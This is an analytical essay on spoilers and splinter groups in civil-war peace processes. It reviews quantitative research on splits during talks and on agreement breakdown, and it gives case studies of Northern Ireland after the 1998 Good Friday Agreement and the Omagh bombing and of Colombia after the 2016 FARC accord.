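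Foreign governments can block a settlement too. *Blocking Resolution* (Cunningham, 2010) analyzed interventions in civil wars since the Second World War and found that states that intervened to pursue their own goals made wars substantially longer. *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* (Ogutcu-Fu, 2020) argues that such states keep influencing their wartime allies after an agreement.

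Having few veto players makes an agreement easier to reach but does not ensure that it will survive. Cunningham compares Rwanda, where the war's two combatants began negotiating early and signed a deal, with Burundi, where negotiations went on for a decade before every significant rebel group had left the war. Rwanda's deal, the Arusha Accords, still collapsed. A count of the parties whose consent a settlement needs can miss a party like the CDR, which could not block the deal but could attack it afterward.

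Rudloff and Findley (2016), in *The downstream effects of combatant fragmentation on civil war recurrence*, found that peace was shorter after civil wars in which an armed group had splintered. They used two datasets of civil wars since the Second World War, and matched wars that had splits with otherwise similar wars that did not. They warn that a government that divides its enemies to end a war may shorten the peace that follows.

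### Splits during peace talks

Negotiating can split a rebel group, though most groups negotiate without a recorded split. Duursma and Fliervoet studied civil wars from 1975 to 2011, using 1,818 observations that each cover one government and one rebel group in one year of active fighting. With other factors held constant, a group had a 0.5% chance of splitting in a year without peace talks and a 3.3% chance in a year with them. If those risks are independent from year to year, a group that negotiates for five years has about a 15% chance of splitting, against 2.5% for a group that does not negotiate.

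Before talks begin, a rebel movement can hold together by putting off arguments about what it is fighting for. Negotiations force its leaders to make concrete demands, and those who disagree may leave. Some commanders may also leave because they would lose power or income if the war ended, or because they want their own seat in the negotiations. The lull in fighting that often comes with talks makes leaving safer, because the government and former comrades are less likely to attack a small new group. Duursma and Fliervoet also allow for deliberate splits, in which leaders divide their own organisation to get more seats in the negotiations.

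The two researchers separated the stages of a peace process and found that the chance of a split was 0.7% in years without a peace process, 2.9% in years when the parties signed an agreement, and 11.6% in years when talks continued without producing one. The last figure surprised them, and it may be partly due to how they classify years. If a split stops the parties from signing, that year counts as one of continuing talks, so the figure could include splits that prevented an agreement as well as splits that the talks caused. They found no statistically significant increase while the parties were carrying out an agreement, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

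Governments and rebels do not enter talks at random, so the years with talks may have been riskier for other reasons. Duursma and Fliervoet therefore repeated the analysis on 1,085 observations chosen to make the years with and without talks more alike. The link weakened but remained, with the odds of a split about three times as high in years with talks, down from about six times in the earlier analysis. The two sets of years still differed after the matching, and the researchers caution against treating the result as proof. Talks are also not the only possible cause of a split. Schubiger argues in *One for All?* that armed groups become more likely to break up when the state attacks the civilians it sees as their supporters.

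Earlier research mostly dated a split to the year when fighting between the new group and the government first killed 25 people. In the data that Duursma and Fliervoet assembled, only 14 of 53 splinter groups reached that level in the calendar year of the split, and the average delay was 3.4 years. Researchers who follow an agreement for two or three years could therefore count it as a success even though a splinter group that will later attack it already exists. The data omit factions that never reached the threshold, so splits must be more common, and the average splinter group less dangerous, than the figures suggest. Duursma and Fliervoet cite Mahoney's finding that small splinter groups often don't last long.

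### Does the violence work?

Michael Findley and Joseph Young studied terrorism during civil wars in a 2015 *Journal of Politics* article. According to *Spoiling for a Fight*, an American University article about their research, they used a large database of civil conflicts and found that terrorism by fringe groups can derail peace processes, and that terrorist attacks after a lull in the violence frequently lead to renewed civil war.

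Findley and Young did not try to classify the attackers' motives. As Young says of Colombia, an attack during talks might be an attempt to wreck them or a demand to be included. Their results therefore concern terrorism around peace processes, only some of which is spoiling in Stedman's sense.

Reiter (2016), in *Who Spoils and Why*, distinguishes violence meant to end an agreement from violence meant to change its terms or how the parties carry it out, and finds the two equally common. His data cover about 300 civil-war agreements from 1990 to 2011, and the attackers include governments, armies and paramilitaries as well as rebels. A group that attacks to get better terms, like Stedman's limited spoilers, may stop once it has them. Reiter concludes that spoiling occurs in predictable circumstances and threatens peace only under specific conditions, which is a much less alarming view than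 the usual one.

Researchers have also studied whether terrorism benefits the rebels who use it. Defense One's *How Terrorism Prolongs Conflict But Loses the War* (2015) describes a study by the political scientist Page Fortna of 104 rebel groups in large civil wars since 1989. None of the groups that deliberately killed large numbers of civilians through terrorist attacks won outright, and groups that avoided terrorism were far more likely to win or to obtain a settlement. But *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Thomas, 2014) found that in African civil wars, rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to get negotiations and concessions. These findings could both be true if terrorism helps a group get negotiations but seldom helps it achieve its final goals.

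Neither study measures success as a spoiler would. The terrorist groups Fortna studied tended to lose, fade away or fight wars that dragged on. A long war is a poor result for rebels who want to govern, but it may suit a faction that wants to prevent a compromise.

### How the results fit together

Nilsson found that the original signatories can keep their peace, and Rudloff and Findley found that civil war can still return early. Both can happen in the same country, because a new war started by a splinter group ends the country's peace even if the original signatories never fire at each other again. Nilsson's results for overall peace point in the same direction as Rudloff and Findley's.

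Her explanation for partial peace may also apply less well to splinter groups. Signatories can prepare for a group they knowingly left out, but they may not expect a faction to break away after the signing. The leaders it deserts lose fighters and perhaps the ability to keep their promises. This is an inference from her argument, and the timing of splits counts partly against it. Splits seem to be most common during talks, so the parties will often know about one before they commit themselves.

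There is some evidence that fragmentation can help end a war. In the computer simulations in *Combatant Fragmentation and the Dynamics of Civil Wars* (2012), fragmentation did not always prolong wars, and wars with fragmented combatants often ended in negotiated agreements. Perhaps a split can leave one faction free to accept terms that the whole movement would have refused. The resulting peace might still be short, because the other faction is still armed. The simulations' results depend on the assumptions built into them, so they are weaker evidence about real wars than Cunningham's data.

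Findley and Young's results are harder to reconcile with Reiter's. "Can derail" and "only under specific conditions" are compatible, but they suggest different responses. If attacks usually fail to end an agreement, the parties can reasonably carry on after one. Young gives this advice, and says that violence during negotiations may not show that the other side is insincere. But in Kydd and Walter's model, carrying on is right only if the target still trusts its partners enough after the attack.

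### The agreements that are missing from the data

All these studies cover only signed agreements. Walter reports in *Committing to Peace* (2002) that formal negotiations took place in only 51% of the civil wars that began between 1940 and 1992, and some of those talks produced no agreement. She attributes such failures to commitment problems. Deals that everyone expected to collapse are therefore largely missing from the data.

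Leaders may avoid signing agreements that they expect spoilers to wreck, which could hide much of the damage that spoilers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 possible agreements, each of which would leave an armed group outside. In 50 of them, the signatories could withstand that group's attacks and would have a 20% chance of going back to war. In the other 50, the attacks would raise the chance to 80%. If leaders can tell the difference, they will sign only the first 50, and 10 of those will fail. If all-inclusive agreements also fail 20% of the time, a researcher comparing the two kinds would conclude that leaving a group out does no harm to the signatories, even though the prospect of attacks had prevented 50 agreements.

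Nilsson recognises the problem and recommends research on the earlier stage, when the parties decide whether to sign. Her theory makes the problem likely, because it assumes that signatories anticipate and allow for attacks from outside the agreement. Her results support the view that partial agreements can work when the parties judge that they can survive such attacks. They are much weaker support for pressing unwilling parties to sign, since those parties may have good reason to refuse.

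Spoilers also choose which agreements to attack, which can make them look more effective than they are. Suppose that 40 of 100 agreements are fragile and have a 60% chance of failing whether or not spoilers attack, while the other 60 are solid and have a 10% chance. Spoilers attack 30 of the fragile agreements and 10 of the solid ones, because they prefer agreements that already look likely to fail. Of the 40 agreements they attack, 19 will fail, or about 48%. Of the 60 they leave alone, 11 will fail, or about 18%. The attacks in this example have no effect, yet they appear to more than double the failure rate. The bias could also run in the other direction. If extremists attack mainly when relations are improving, as Kydd and Walter suggest, they will choose agreements that would otherwise have done well, and the data will understate the damage. Statistical adjustments can help only to the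 extent that researchers have measured the factors that guided the attackers' choices.

Datasets that require at least 25 deaths a year can also miss spoilers. A faction that kills ten people a year, including the minister responsible for carrying out the agreement, might halt the peace process without appearing in the data.

### What base rate does the evidence support?

Nilsson's data provide the closest thing to a base rate. By the end of 2004, signatories had gone back to war with each other after 29 of the 82 agreements (35%). After 45 agreements (55%), the government was fighting at least one party to the original war, whether or not that party had signed. If both counts cover the same 82 agreements, the 16 additional cases were partial peaces, in which the signatories kept their agreement while the government fought a group that had not signed.

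These percentages depend on how long she followed each agreement. By 2004, some had been in force for over a decade and others for only a year, so more may have failed later. Dividing the number of failures by the number of yearly observations gives a rough average annual risk of failure of 10% for peace among the signatories and 19% for overall peace.

The evidence supports only a rough rate of breakdown from all causes, about one signed agreement in three over an average of less than four years of observation. Neither figure isolates the agreements that spoilers wrecked, and none of the other studies provides that rate. The 29 breakdowns include cases in which signatories never meant to comply, and probably others in which they were afraid to disarm or fell out over matters unrelated to an attack. Nilsson's data do not show which side started the fighting. The figures also omit agreements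 that spoilers prevented and those they crippled while killing fewer than 25 people a year.

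## Why did the 1998 agreement in Northern Ireland survive its splinter groups?

Four months after the parties in Northern Ireland reached the Good Friday Agreement of 10 April 1998, a republican splinter group set off a car bomb in the town of Omagh and killed 29 people. It was the deadliest attack inside Northern Ireland in almost thirty years of conflict. Under Nilsson's rules it would not count as a breakdown of peace, because she starts counting in the year after the signing. That result is right here, because the parties to the agreement did not go back to war with each other over Omagh and have not since.

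Republicans want Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom and unite with the Republic of Ireland. Their largest armed group was the Provisional IRA, whose political wing was Sinn Féin. Unionists want to stay in the United Kingdom, and the armed groups on their side call themselves loyalist. Under the agreement, the two communities would share power in a regional government, new bodies would link it with the Republic, and the Republic would amend its constitution to accept that Northern Ireland's status could change only by consent.

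### How the republicans split

The first split came in November 1986, when Sinn Féin voted to end its policy of refusing seats in the Irish parliament and about 100 people walked out. Their leaders founded a rival party, Republican Sinn Féin. As Lynn recounts in *Dissident Republican Groupings, and a Chronology of Dissident Republican Activity, 1994-2011*, some people regard the Continuity IRA as that party's armed wing, which the party denies. The Continuity IRA became publicly known in July 1996, when it bombed a hotel in Enniskillen.

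The Provisional IRA broke its own ceasefire before the 1998 agreement. It had stopped fighting in August 1994, but one side insisted that the armed groups start to disarm before all-party talks, and the other side refused. On 22 January 1996 the International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996), chaired by the former US senator George Mitchell, proposed that the groups disarm during the talks. Its report also said that no significant group was actively trying to end the consensus for peace. Eighteen days later the Provisional IRA exploded a lorry bomb in London's Docklands, killing two people.

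The Provisional IRA had issued a statement an hour before the attack, so nobody could blame a breakaway faction. The Irish Times' *Paramilitaries on ceasefire* gives the slow progress of negotiations as the IRA's reason. If so, the violence was meant to change the peace process rather than end it, a distinction Reiter draws. The IRA restored its ceasefire in July 1997, and Sinn Féin entered the talks in September.

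Entering the talks split the movement again. To take part, Sinn Féin had to accept six principles of democracy and non-violence from Mitchell's report, and in November about a dozen members in the border town of Dundalk resigned over them. Members of the Provisional IRA left at about the same time and formed the Real IRA. Early estimates were of 100 to 200 members, believed to include the Provisionals' former quartermaster-general and former head of engineering. In Munster, in the south of Ireland, the group took over much of the Provisionals' membership and infrastructure, according to Magill's *Inside The Real IRA*. The 32 County Sovereignty Committee, a political group with similar views, denied any link with the Real IRA.

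The timing fits Duursma and Fliervoet's finding that rebel groups tend to split during talks. It also gave the other parties five months' warning. They reached the agreement knowing that dissident republicans, those who reject the peace process, were bombing town centres. In March 1998 the Garda, the Irish police, found a 1,300-pound bomb in Dundalk. Eight days before the agreement they intercepted another of about 1,000 pounds at a ferry port near Dublin.

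The Loyalist Volunteer Force (LVF) was the main loyalist group to reject the process. Members of a small republican group, the Irish National Liberation Army (INLA), killed the LVF's leader, Billy Wright, inside the Maze prison in December 1997. Two smaller loyalist groups, the Red Hand Defenders and the Orange Volunteers, appeared in 1998. According to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Cease Fire*, the LVF declared a ceasefire before the referendum on the agreement and campaigned for a no vote. While it kept to the ceasefire, it was an opponent of the agreement but not a spoiler in Stedman's sense.

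### Omagh and the three weeks that followed

On 1 August 1998 a Real IRA car bomb in Banbridge injured 35 people. Two weeks later, on a Saturday afternoon, the group left another in the centre of Omagh, which was full of families buying school uniforms. A caller gave a warning about 40 minutes before the explosion. The police thought the bomb was at the courthouse, roughly 400 metres away, and many of the dead and injured had moved from there towards the bomb. Melaugh's *The Omagh Bomb* lists 29 dead (nine children, 14 women and six men) and 220 injured. Some accounts give the toll as 31 because one of the women was pregnant with twins.

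Gerry Adams, the president of Sinn Féin, unequivocally condemned the bombing. Melaugh notes that no member of the party had ever used the word "condemnation" about republican violence before. Three days after the attack, the Real IRA admitted responsibility, said it had not meant to kill anyone, and suspended its operations. According to The Irish Times' *Omagh bombing*, the group blamed the police for failing to respond to clear warnings. On 22 August the INLA declared a ceasefire, and an estimated 60,000 people gathered in Omagh for a day of reflection.

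Both governments recalled their parliaments to pass emergency laws, which were ready by 3 September. The Irish law curtailed the right to silence, allowed longer detention and created an offence of directing terrorism. Bertie Ahern, the Irish prime minister, admitted that people could call such measures "draconian". Some members of parliament in London complained that the government was rushing its bill.

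On 7 September, 23 days after the bomb, the Real IRA announced a complete end to its campaign. *Real IRA ends its deadly campaign* (McKittrick, 1998) describes three pressures on the group: the police and the new laws, public disgust, and signs that the Provisional IRA was preparing to move against it. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, gives much the same account. The Continuity IRA refused to call a ceasefire.

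These pressures explain why one splinter group stopped for a while, but not why unionists kept dealing with Sinn Féin after republicans had killed 29 people.

### The vote on both sides of the border

On 22 May 1998, 71% of voters in Northern Ireland and 94% of voters in the Republic approved the agreement. Turnout was 81% in the North and 56% in the South, so about 58% of the northern electorate and 53% of the southern one voted yes. It was the first vote across the whole island since the general election of 1918. Dissident republicans claimed to be fighting for the right of the Irish people as a whole to govern themselves, but majorities in both parts of the island had now backed the agreement. Ahern made this argument in September, when he told the Continuity IRA that the people had already given their answer.

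The votes did not deter the Real IRA, which attacked a police base in Newry and bombed Banbridge within the next three months. They probably had more effect on everyone else. A government with that much support could pass harsh laws against the dissidents at little political risk. The referendum also gave the agreement's opponents a nonviolent way to oppose it, which the LVF took. But unionists were much more evenly divided than nationalists, which the overall figure for Northern Ireland did not show. This was a weakness because the agreement could not work without unionists in government.

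### Seventeen days' exclusion

The six Mitchell principles committed each party to peaceful means and to disarmament that an independent commission could verify. Parties also had to oppose any attempt by others to influence the talks by force, and use only peaceful methods to change an outcome they disliked. Any participant could complain that a party had "demonstrably dishonoured" the principles, and the two governments would decide what to do.

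Sinn Féin joined the talks on 15 September 1997. The next day, a day before the Ulster Unionist Party joined, a 400-pound bomb exploded in Markethill, County Armagh. The Provisional IRA denied involvement and Sinn Féin kept its place. The Continuity IRA later claimed the bomb. In Kydd and Walter's model, unionists should have lost trust in Sinn Féin after such an attack unless somebody could establish who was responsible. The governments judged responsibility separately from the fact of the attack, and the talks continued.

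In February 1998 the British and Irish governments used the same procedure against Sinn Féin. After two murders in Belfast, the chief constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary (RUC), then Northern Ireland's police force, concluded that the IRA was involved in both, and the governments accepted his conclusion. Their *Governments' Statement on the Suspension of Sinn Féin from Talks* (1998) notes that the IRA had said its ceasefire was intact but had not explicitly denied the killings, whereas it had explicitly denied involvement in the Markethill attack. The governments excluded Sinn Féin on 20 February and said they expected it back on 9 March if the ceasefire held. Sinn Féin was present when the talks resumed on 23 March, according to The Irish Times' *Major events in the peace process*, and the parties reached agreement 18 days later.

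This procedure had serious flaws as a trial. The British government was both accuser and joint judge, and some parties complained that it had shown them too little evidence to say who had committed the murders. The governments replied that the process was political, not legal. They had a practical reason to act, because the Ulster Unionists would have walked out if Sinn Féin had gone unpunished, as The Irish Times' *Governments keep door open for Sinn Fein* explained at the time. But they also needed Sinn Féin to return before the talks ended.

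Gary McMichael, who led the loyalist Ulster Democratic Party, pointed out the obvious flaw in such a light penalty. His party was linked to the Ulster Freedom Fighters, and it had left the talks in January, ahead of its own expulsion, after the Freedom Fighters admitted to killings. According to the Irish diplomat Cooney (1998), McMichael complained that, by the governments' logic, his party would be excluded for only two weeks if the Freedom Fighters shot someone the following week. The scheme probably worked because the deadline was close and no party wanted to be absent when the others settled. It could do nothing about the Real IRA, which was not in the talks and so could not be threatened with expulsion.

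### Prisoners and the ceasefires

The agreement allowed paramilitary prisoners out early, but only if their organisation was observing a ceasefire. The first left prison on 11 September 1998, according to The Independent's chronology. Prisoners also mattered politically, because few politicians had as much standing in their movements. In May 1998, the Irish authorities let some IRA prisoners out to attend Sinn Féin's conference, where 331 of the 350 delegates voted to let the party sit in the new Northern Ireland Assembly. Republicans celebrated the prisoners' appearance, but it angered many people outside the movement.

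The LVF and the INLA both declared ceasefires in the months before the prisoner releases began. The timing suggests that the prospect of release influenced them, but the INLA's political party cited the Omagh bombing as its reason for urging a ceasefire. The incentive was weaker for the Real IRA because the authorities made clear that anyone jailed over Omagh would not qualify for early release. The scheme therefore offered nothing to the members who faced the longest sentences.

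Prisoners could not always persuade the rest of their organisation to follow them, either. In 2002, Real IRA prisoners in Portlaoise jail declared that the group was at an end, according to The Irish Times' *Real IRA announces plans to disband*. The Independent reported that members outside responded by threatening new attacks.

### Threats from the Provisional IRA

On the night of 1 September 1998, pairs of unmasked men visited the homes of about 60 dissidents within 90 minutes. They read out a statement from the Provisional IRA's ruling Army Council that gave the Real IRA a fortnight to disband. Some callers apologised and said they were only following orders, while others told people that they would be shot. This account, in the Irish Times' *Provisionals tell \`Real IRA' to disband*, came from dissidents, and the Provisionals refused to comment. But *Omagh bomb group calls ceasefire*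 (1998), in the republican newspaper An Phoblacht, confirms that the IRA had publicly demanded that the Real IRA disband.

The threats were a blunt form of own-side policing. The Provisionals knew who the dissidents were and where they lived, and some of those who delivered the threats knew them personally. The Real IRA gave up its campaign within a week, but police surveillance and public anger were also intense that week, so it is impossible to say how much the threats contributed.

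The dissidents disagreed about whether the threats were serious. Some thought the Provisionals would have to act or look impotent. Others thought ordinary republicans would not tolerate an attack, or that unionists would use one to have Sinn Féin expelled from the new institutions. Holland, a columnist for the Irish Echo in New York, pointed out that the Mitchell principles, which the Real IRA hated, were probably protecting it. In 1992, before Sinn Féin had accepted any such principles, a smaller republican group ignored a similar warning to disband. Its leader was then murdered and dozens of its activists seriously wounded in one night.

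Bueno de Mesquita lists the crackdown on the Real IRA as an example of help from former militants, but the Provisionals were not quite former militants in 1998. They still had their weapons, which was why people took the threats seriously, and unionists were demanding that they disarm.

### Two police forces and their informers

Bombers had long found refuge across the Irish border, and the car used in the Omagh bombing came from Carrickmacross, on the southern side. The agreement therefore depended on two states pursuing the same people. In July 1998 police in Dublin, Dundalk and England arrested nine people they accused of planning a fire-bombing campaign in London. After Omagh, the Garda made 99 arrests and took statements from more than 480 people. In evidence reported in The Irish Times' *Omagh bombing lawyers question whether fingerprints were ever sent to Scotland Yard* (2026), a senior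 Garda detective described the exchange of information with the RUC as "seamless".

He was speaking to the Omagh Bombing Inquiry, which the British government ordered to examine whether British state authorities could reasonably have prevented the attack. The inquiry opened in 2024. By mid-November 2026 it had heard a great deal of evidence, much of it about information that did not reach the people who needed it, but it had made no findings.

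On 4 August 1998 an anonymous caller told police that there would be an attack in Omagh on the 15th, but they did not act on the warning. The caller named the Continuity IRA, which may have been the wrong group. Nuala O'Loan, Northern Ireland's first police ombudsman, told the inquiry that it must now decide whether the bombing could have been prevented. She also said that if investigators had linked the earlier Real IRA bombings, they might have hindered the group (The Irish Times, *‘Something could have been done’ to prevent Omagh bombing*, 2026). She testified that when she was about to publish a critical report in 2001, the chief constable told her that she would destroy the peace process. She published the report, and the peace process continued.

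The security services also had an informer high up in the dissident movement. In April 1998 David Rupert, whom MI5 and the FBI were running jointly, reported that Omagh was a possible target and that the dissidents had decided to give shorter warnings. *A Report into the Omagh Bombing, 15 August 1998* states that the detectives investigating the attack never received this information. One witness, a former Omagh investigator, told the inquiry in November 2026 that he believed one of the men who brought the bomb to Omagh was a source for the Garda and MI5, according to Village's *The Tragedy of Omagh-ission*.

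Omagh is weak evidence against the value of infiltration, because handlers have every reason to keep quiet about the attacks that informers stop, which leaves a public record full of failures. The best argument for infiltration is that the dissidents have kept trying for more than 25 years and have never managed a sustained campaign.

### Independent monitors

Mitchell's report recommended that an independent commission verify disarmament and that the process "suggest neither victory nor defeat". Armed groups could hand over their weapons, reveal where they were or destroy them themselves. Nobody would face prosecution for possessing the weapons, and the police would not test them for evidence. The governments set up the commission in August 1997 under a Canadian general, John de Chastelain. The Provisional IRA did not finish disarming until September 2005, so verified disarmament cannot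 explain why the agreement survived the Omagh bombing seven years earlier.

From 2004 to 2011, the Independent Monitoring Commission published regular reports on what each paramilitary group was doing, including groups whose political allies were in the peace process. Lynn's account draws on these reports and shows how finely they distinguished between factions. The commission described the Irish Republican Liberation Army, which appeared in Belfast in 2008, as little more than criminals using republican aims as an excuse. It noted that another new group, Saor Uladh, had not yet carried out any operations. It said the political party éirígí was not involved in paramilitary activity, but criticised its ambiguity about the use of force.

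The reports on the Provisional IRA mattered most to unionists. In 1998 the main evidence that the Provisionals had stopped fighting came from the IRA itself and from a police force that republicans distrusted. A standing commission could assess after every shooting whether they had stopped, and Kydd and Walter recommend using outside monitors in this way. In 2006 the commission found that the Provisionals had abandoned terrorism, and power-sharing returned the following year. The IRA had also disarmed by then, so it is hard to judge how much the reports contributed.

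### What the peace has cost

The government that the agreement created has been much less stable than the peace. The parties took until December 1999 to form it. The British government suspended it after 72 days because de Chastelain's commission had no information from the IRA about when disarmament would start. It came back in May 2000, but a later suspension lasted from October 2002 to May 2007. These failures arose from disputes among the parties to the agreement, chiefly over the Provisional IRA's weapons and activities, rather than from dissident bombs.

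The dissidents, meanwhile, returned to violence. By December 1998 Real IRA members were reportedly helping the Continuity IRA, and in September 2000 the Real IRA was believed to have fired a rocket at the London headquarters of MI6. In March 2009 it shot dead two British soldiers, and two days later the Continuity IRA killed a police officer. In 2012 the Real IRA merged with three other groups to form the New IRA, according to Mapping Militants' *Real Irish Republican Army*.

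People in republican districts have also lived with coercion from groups on both sides of the split. The men who made the visits in September 1998 told members of the Sovereignty Movement, as the Committee was by then called, that they had no right to speak against the peace process. In 2000 a gunman killed Joseph O'Connor, a suspected Real IRA member, in west Belfast, and most commentators blamed the Provisionals. A vigilante group in Derry, Republican Action Against Drugs, shot alleged dealers in the legs and admitted killing a man in 2012. Anyone who credits own-side policing with protecting the agreement has to count these harms too.

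The official threat level in Northern Ireland in March 2026 was "substantial", which means that an attack is likely. The chief constable put it at the low end of that range and hoped to reach "moderate" by 2030. The Irish Times' *Dissident republicans* (2026) compares police figures for 2016/17 and 2025/26:

| | 2016/17 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Security-related deaths | 5 | 0 |
| Bombing incidents | 29 | 19 |
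| Shooting incidents | 61 | 8 |

Shootings fell by 87% but bombings by only about a third, and the New IRA is still attempting attacks. In April 2026 a hijacked car exploded outside a police station in Dunmurry while officers were evacuating nearby homes. In July the Garda stopped a car carrying Semtex near Carrickmacross. Marisa McGlinchey, a political scientist who has interviewed dissidents, says they know they cannot mount a large campaign and want to remind people that they exist. MI5 has told a parliamentary committee that it does not think total suppression is realistic.

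### Did Omagh strengthen the agreement?

Melaugh notes in *Chronology following the Omagh Bomb, 15 August 1998* that many people hoped at the time that Omagh would prove a turning point. It quickly led Sinn Féin to condemn a republican bombing, two armed groups to declare ceasefires, and both parliaments to pass laws that they would hardly have considered in July. The group that bombed Omagh had exploded a similar bomb in Banbridge two weeks earlier, but because nobody died, none of these changes followed.

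All of those changes weakened the Real IRA, at least for a year or so, but there is much less sign that they strengthened the agreement. Voters had already approved it and, in June, elected the Assembly, and the LVF had declared an end to its campaign a week before the bomb. The signatories also came no closer to settling their hardest dispute, which was over IRA disarmament. In the week the Real IRA ended its campaign, the unionist First Minister, David Trimble, repeated that he would not enter government with Sinn Féin until the IRA began to disarm, according to The Irish Times' *\`Real IRA' halts campaign and Trimble meets Adams*. The parties did not form a government for another 15 months.

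The agreement was still at risk after the Omagh bombing. In 1994 the main loyalist groups had made their ceasefire depend on an end to all republican violence. Read literally, that allowed them to go back to war after Omagh, and people at the time worried about how they would respond. The ceasefire held, probably in part because nobody seriously suspected the Provisional IRA of the attack. The Real IRA had used its own code word and soon admitted responsibility, and Sinn Féin had condemned the bombing.

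The Docklands bomb of 1996 killed two people, far fewer than Omagh, but it was the work of the Provisional IRA, whose word the other parties needed to trust. Sinn Féin did not enter the talks for another 19 months.

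## Why did armed factions multiply after Colombia's 2016 peace accord?

In October 2016 Colombians narrowly rejected a peace accord between their government and the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla army, whereas voters in Northern Ireland had approved their agreement by a wide margin. President Juan Manuel Santos negotiated changes and signed a new text on 24 November, which Congress ratified within a week. More than 13,000 FARC members then disarmed, and most of them have stayed out of the fighting since. But new armed groups formed and older ones grew. In October 2026 Colombia's ambassador to the United Nations put the membership of illegal armed groups at 29,004, up from 20,420 in 2016, according to Infobae's *ONU renovó hasta 2027 la Misión de Verificación en Colombia* (2026).

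### What each side promised

The FARC had fought the state since 1964, in a conflict that killed some 450,000 people, according to Hindustan Times' *Ten years after Colombia’s peace deal, violence is rising again*. Under the accord, it would disarm, hand over its assets to compensate victims, and become a political party with seats in Congress for eight years. In exchange, the state would help the fighters return to civilian life and develop the regions the FARC had dominated. It would also give 3 million hectares to landless farmers within 12 years and help farmers replace coca, the raw material of cocaine. Former fighters and soldiers who admitted their crimes before a new court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, would make reparations instead of going to prison.

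The FARC could do most of its part in a few months, while the state's part would take 15 years. The FARC would therefore have no army left to pressure the government by the time anyone could tell whether the government was keeping its promises on land. The accord tried to solve this commitment problem with outside monitors and legal guarantees.

The plebiscite weakened those guarantees. The No side won by less than half a percentage point, and many of its voters objected that commanders guilty of grave crimes would sit in Congress instead of going to prison. The negotiators then made more than fifty changes, one of which kept everything except the parts on fundamental rights out of the Constitution, according to HeadTopics' *Diez años del Acuerdo de Paz*. Santos did not risk a second vote. Hernán Cadavid, a senator who opposes the accord, said that ignoring the people's answer left it mortally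 wounded, in an Associated Press interview carried in Gestión's *Colombia aún lucha por reconciliarse y frenar la violencia*.

Opponents like Cadavid use votes rather than violence, so they are not spoilers. But in 2018 their candidate, Iván Duque, won the presidency and became responsible for carrying out an accord he had campaigned against.

The disarmament itself went well. Colombia's Truth Commission counted 13,609 demobilised guerrillas, and the FARC handed over 8,894 weapons within six months of the signing, according to RTVE's *Diez años del acuerdo de paz en Colombia* (2026). Other counts of the fighters range from about 13,200 to more than 14,100. In 2017 the country's homicide rate fell to 24.8 per 100,000 people, the lowest in more than 30 years.

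### Three kinds of armed opponent

Some FARC units never joined the peace. In mid-2016, before the final signing, a commander known as Iván Mordisco refused to demobilise his front in the south-eastern jungles. Other units and new recruits gathered around him, and the network became the Estado Mayor Central (EMC, "central general staff"). In April 2026 the EMC bombed a main road in the department of Cauca, hitting a bus and killing 21 civilians, as the United Nations (2026) reported to the Security Council in June.

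The EMC looks like one of Stedman's outside spoilers, but its goals are hard to identify. It uses the FARC's revolutionary language, which suggests a total spoiler, yet it funds itself with coca and illegal gold, and in 2023 it entered peace talks of its own. Its car bombs have hit police stations and army bases, much as the FARC's used to. These attacks are part of a war against the state, and it is hard to tell how far they are also meant to undermine the 2016 accord.

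Iván Márquez led the FARC's negotiators in Havana. On 29 August 2019, nearly three years after the signing, he announced that he was taking up arms again, saying the state had betrayed the agreement. He called his group the Segunda Marquetalia, after the hamlet where the FARC began. The group comes closest to an inside spoiler because Márquez had been one of the accord's main architects, but unlike an inside spoiler, he left openly and after the FARC had given up its army.

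Márquez's motive is as hard to read as Habyarimana's was in Rwanda. In April 2018 Colombian authorities arrested his ally Jesús Santrich, at the United States' request, on a charge of conspiring to export cocaine after the accord took effect. Santrich had broken the deal first if the charge was true, but if it was a trap, as Márquez's camp maintained, Márquez had good reason to fear he would be next. He could not bring the FARC back to war with him, because its last commander, Rodrigo Londoño, and most of the rank and file stayed with the accord.

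The ELN, a rival guerrilla army, and the Clan del Golfo, a drug-trafficking force that grew out of right-wing paramilitaries, were never parties to the accord, so they were not defectors. They fit Stedman's definition worst of all, because the FARC's departure helped them by removing their strongest competitor. They had more to fear from the state's commitments under the accord, which would have brought police, roads and legal crops into the places where they made their money, but those commitments mostly went unfulfilled.

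### Money and empty territory

Coca gave all of these groups something to fight over. The area under cultivation rose 79%, from 146,000 hectares in 2016 to 261,000 in 2024. The accord cannot be the only cause, since UN surveys show that the area had already roughly tripled between 2013 and 2016. Some farmers may have planted more during the talks because they hoped to be paid to stop growing coca. The United Nations also reports that illegal mining is a growing cause of disputes between the groups.

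Coca had funded war in Colombia for decades, and for much of that time the FARC decided who could buy and sell it in the regions it controlled. When the FARC left, someone else took over taxing the trade, and in most places it was not the state. MercoPress' *El acuerdo de paz de Colombia cumple diez años* (2026) describes the ELN, FARC dissidents and the Clan del Golfo competing for coca routes, gold mines and border crossings in areas the government never occupied. Hugo Acero, a security expert at the National University of Colombia, told RTVE that the Santos government had spread the idea that peace with the FARC would end the violence, although the ELN was still fighting.

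Four years after the signing, an assessment on the monitoring site Colombia Peace found that the government was invisible in Bajo Cauca, Catatumbo, Tumaco and La Macarena, among other areas. In some of them its only presence was troops, and often there were none. Coca or gold is plentiful in these regions, and armed groups have fought over most of them since.

The dissidents also appear to be mainly new recruits. Of the 13,609 people who demobilised, about 11,000 are still in the reintegration programme and around 500 have been murdered. Even if the remaining 2,100 had all gone back to war, they would make up only about a fifth of the dissident forces, which had some 11,000 members in 2026. Many of the 2,100 surely died of other causes or left the programme without rejoining the war. Some of the other dissidents belonged to fronts that never disarmed, but those fronts were small in 2016.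 "FARC dissidents" is therefore a somewhat misleading name for armies that have done most of their recruiting since the FARC ceased to exist, and many of their recruits are children.

### Killings of former fighters

By late June 2026 the United Nations had counted 493 murders of former FARC members since the signing, and by September it had confirmed eight more. Colombia's human rights ombudsman has counted 521.

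The UN's June figure works out to about 51 killings a year among 13,609 people, or some 380 per 100,000. Dilia Consuelo Fuertes, a doctor who served with the FARC, told the Associated Press that former fighters die by homicide at 15 times the rate of the general population, which matches the UN figure if the comparison is with the 2017 national rate. That comparison is a little unfair, because the national rate includes children and city dwellers, and young men in the same rural districts also face far more danger than the average Colombian.

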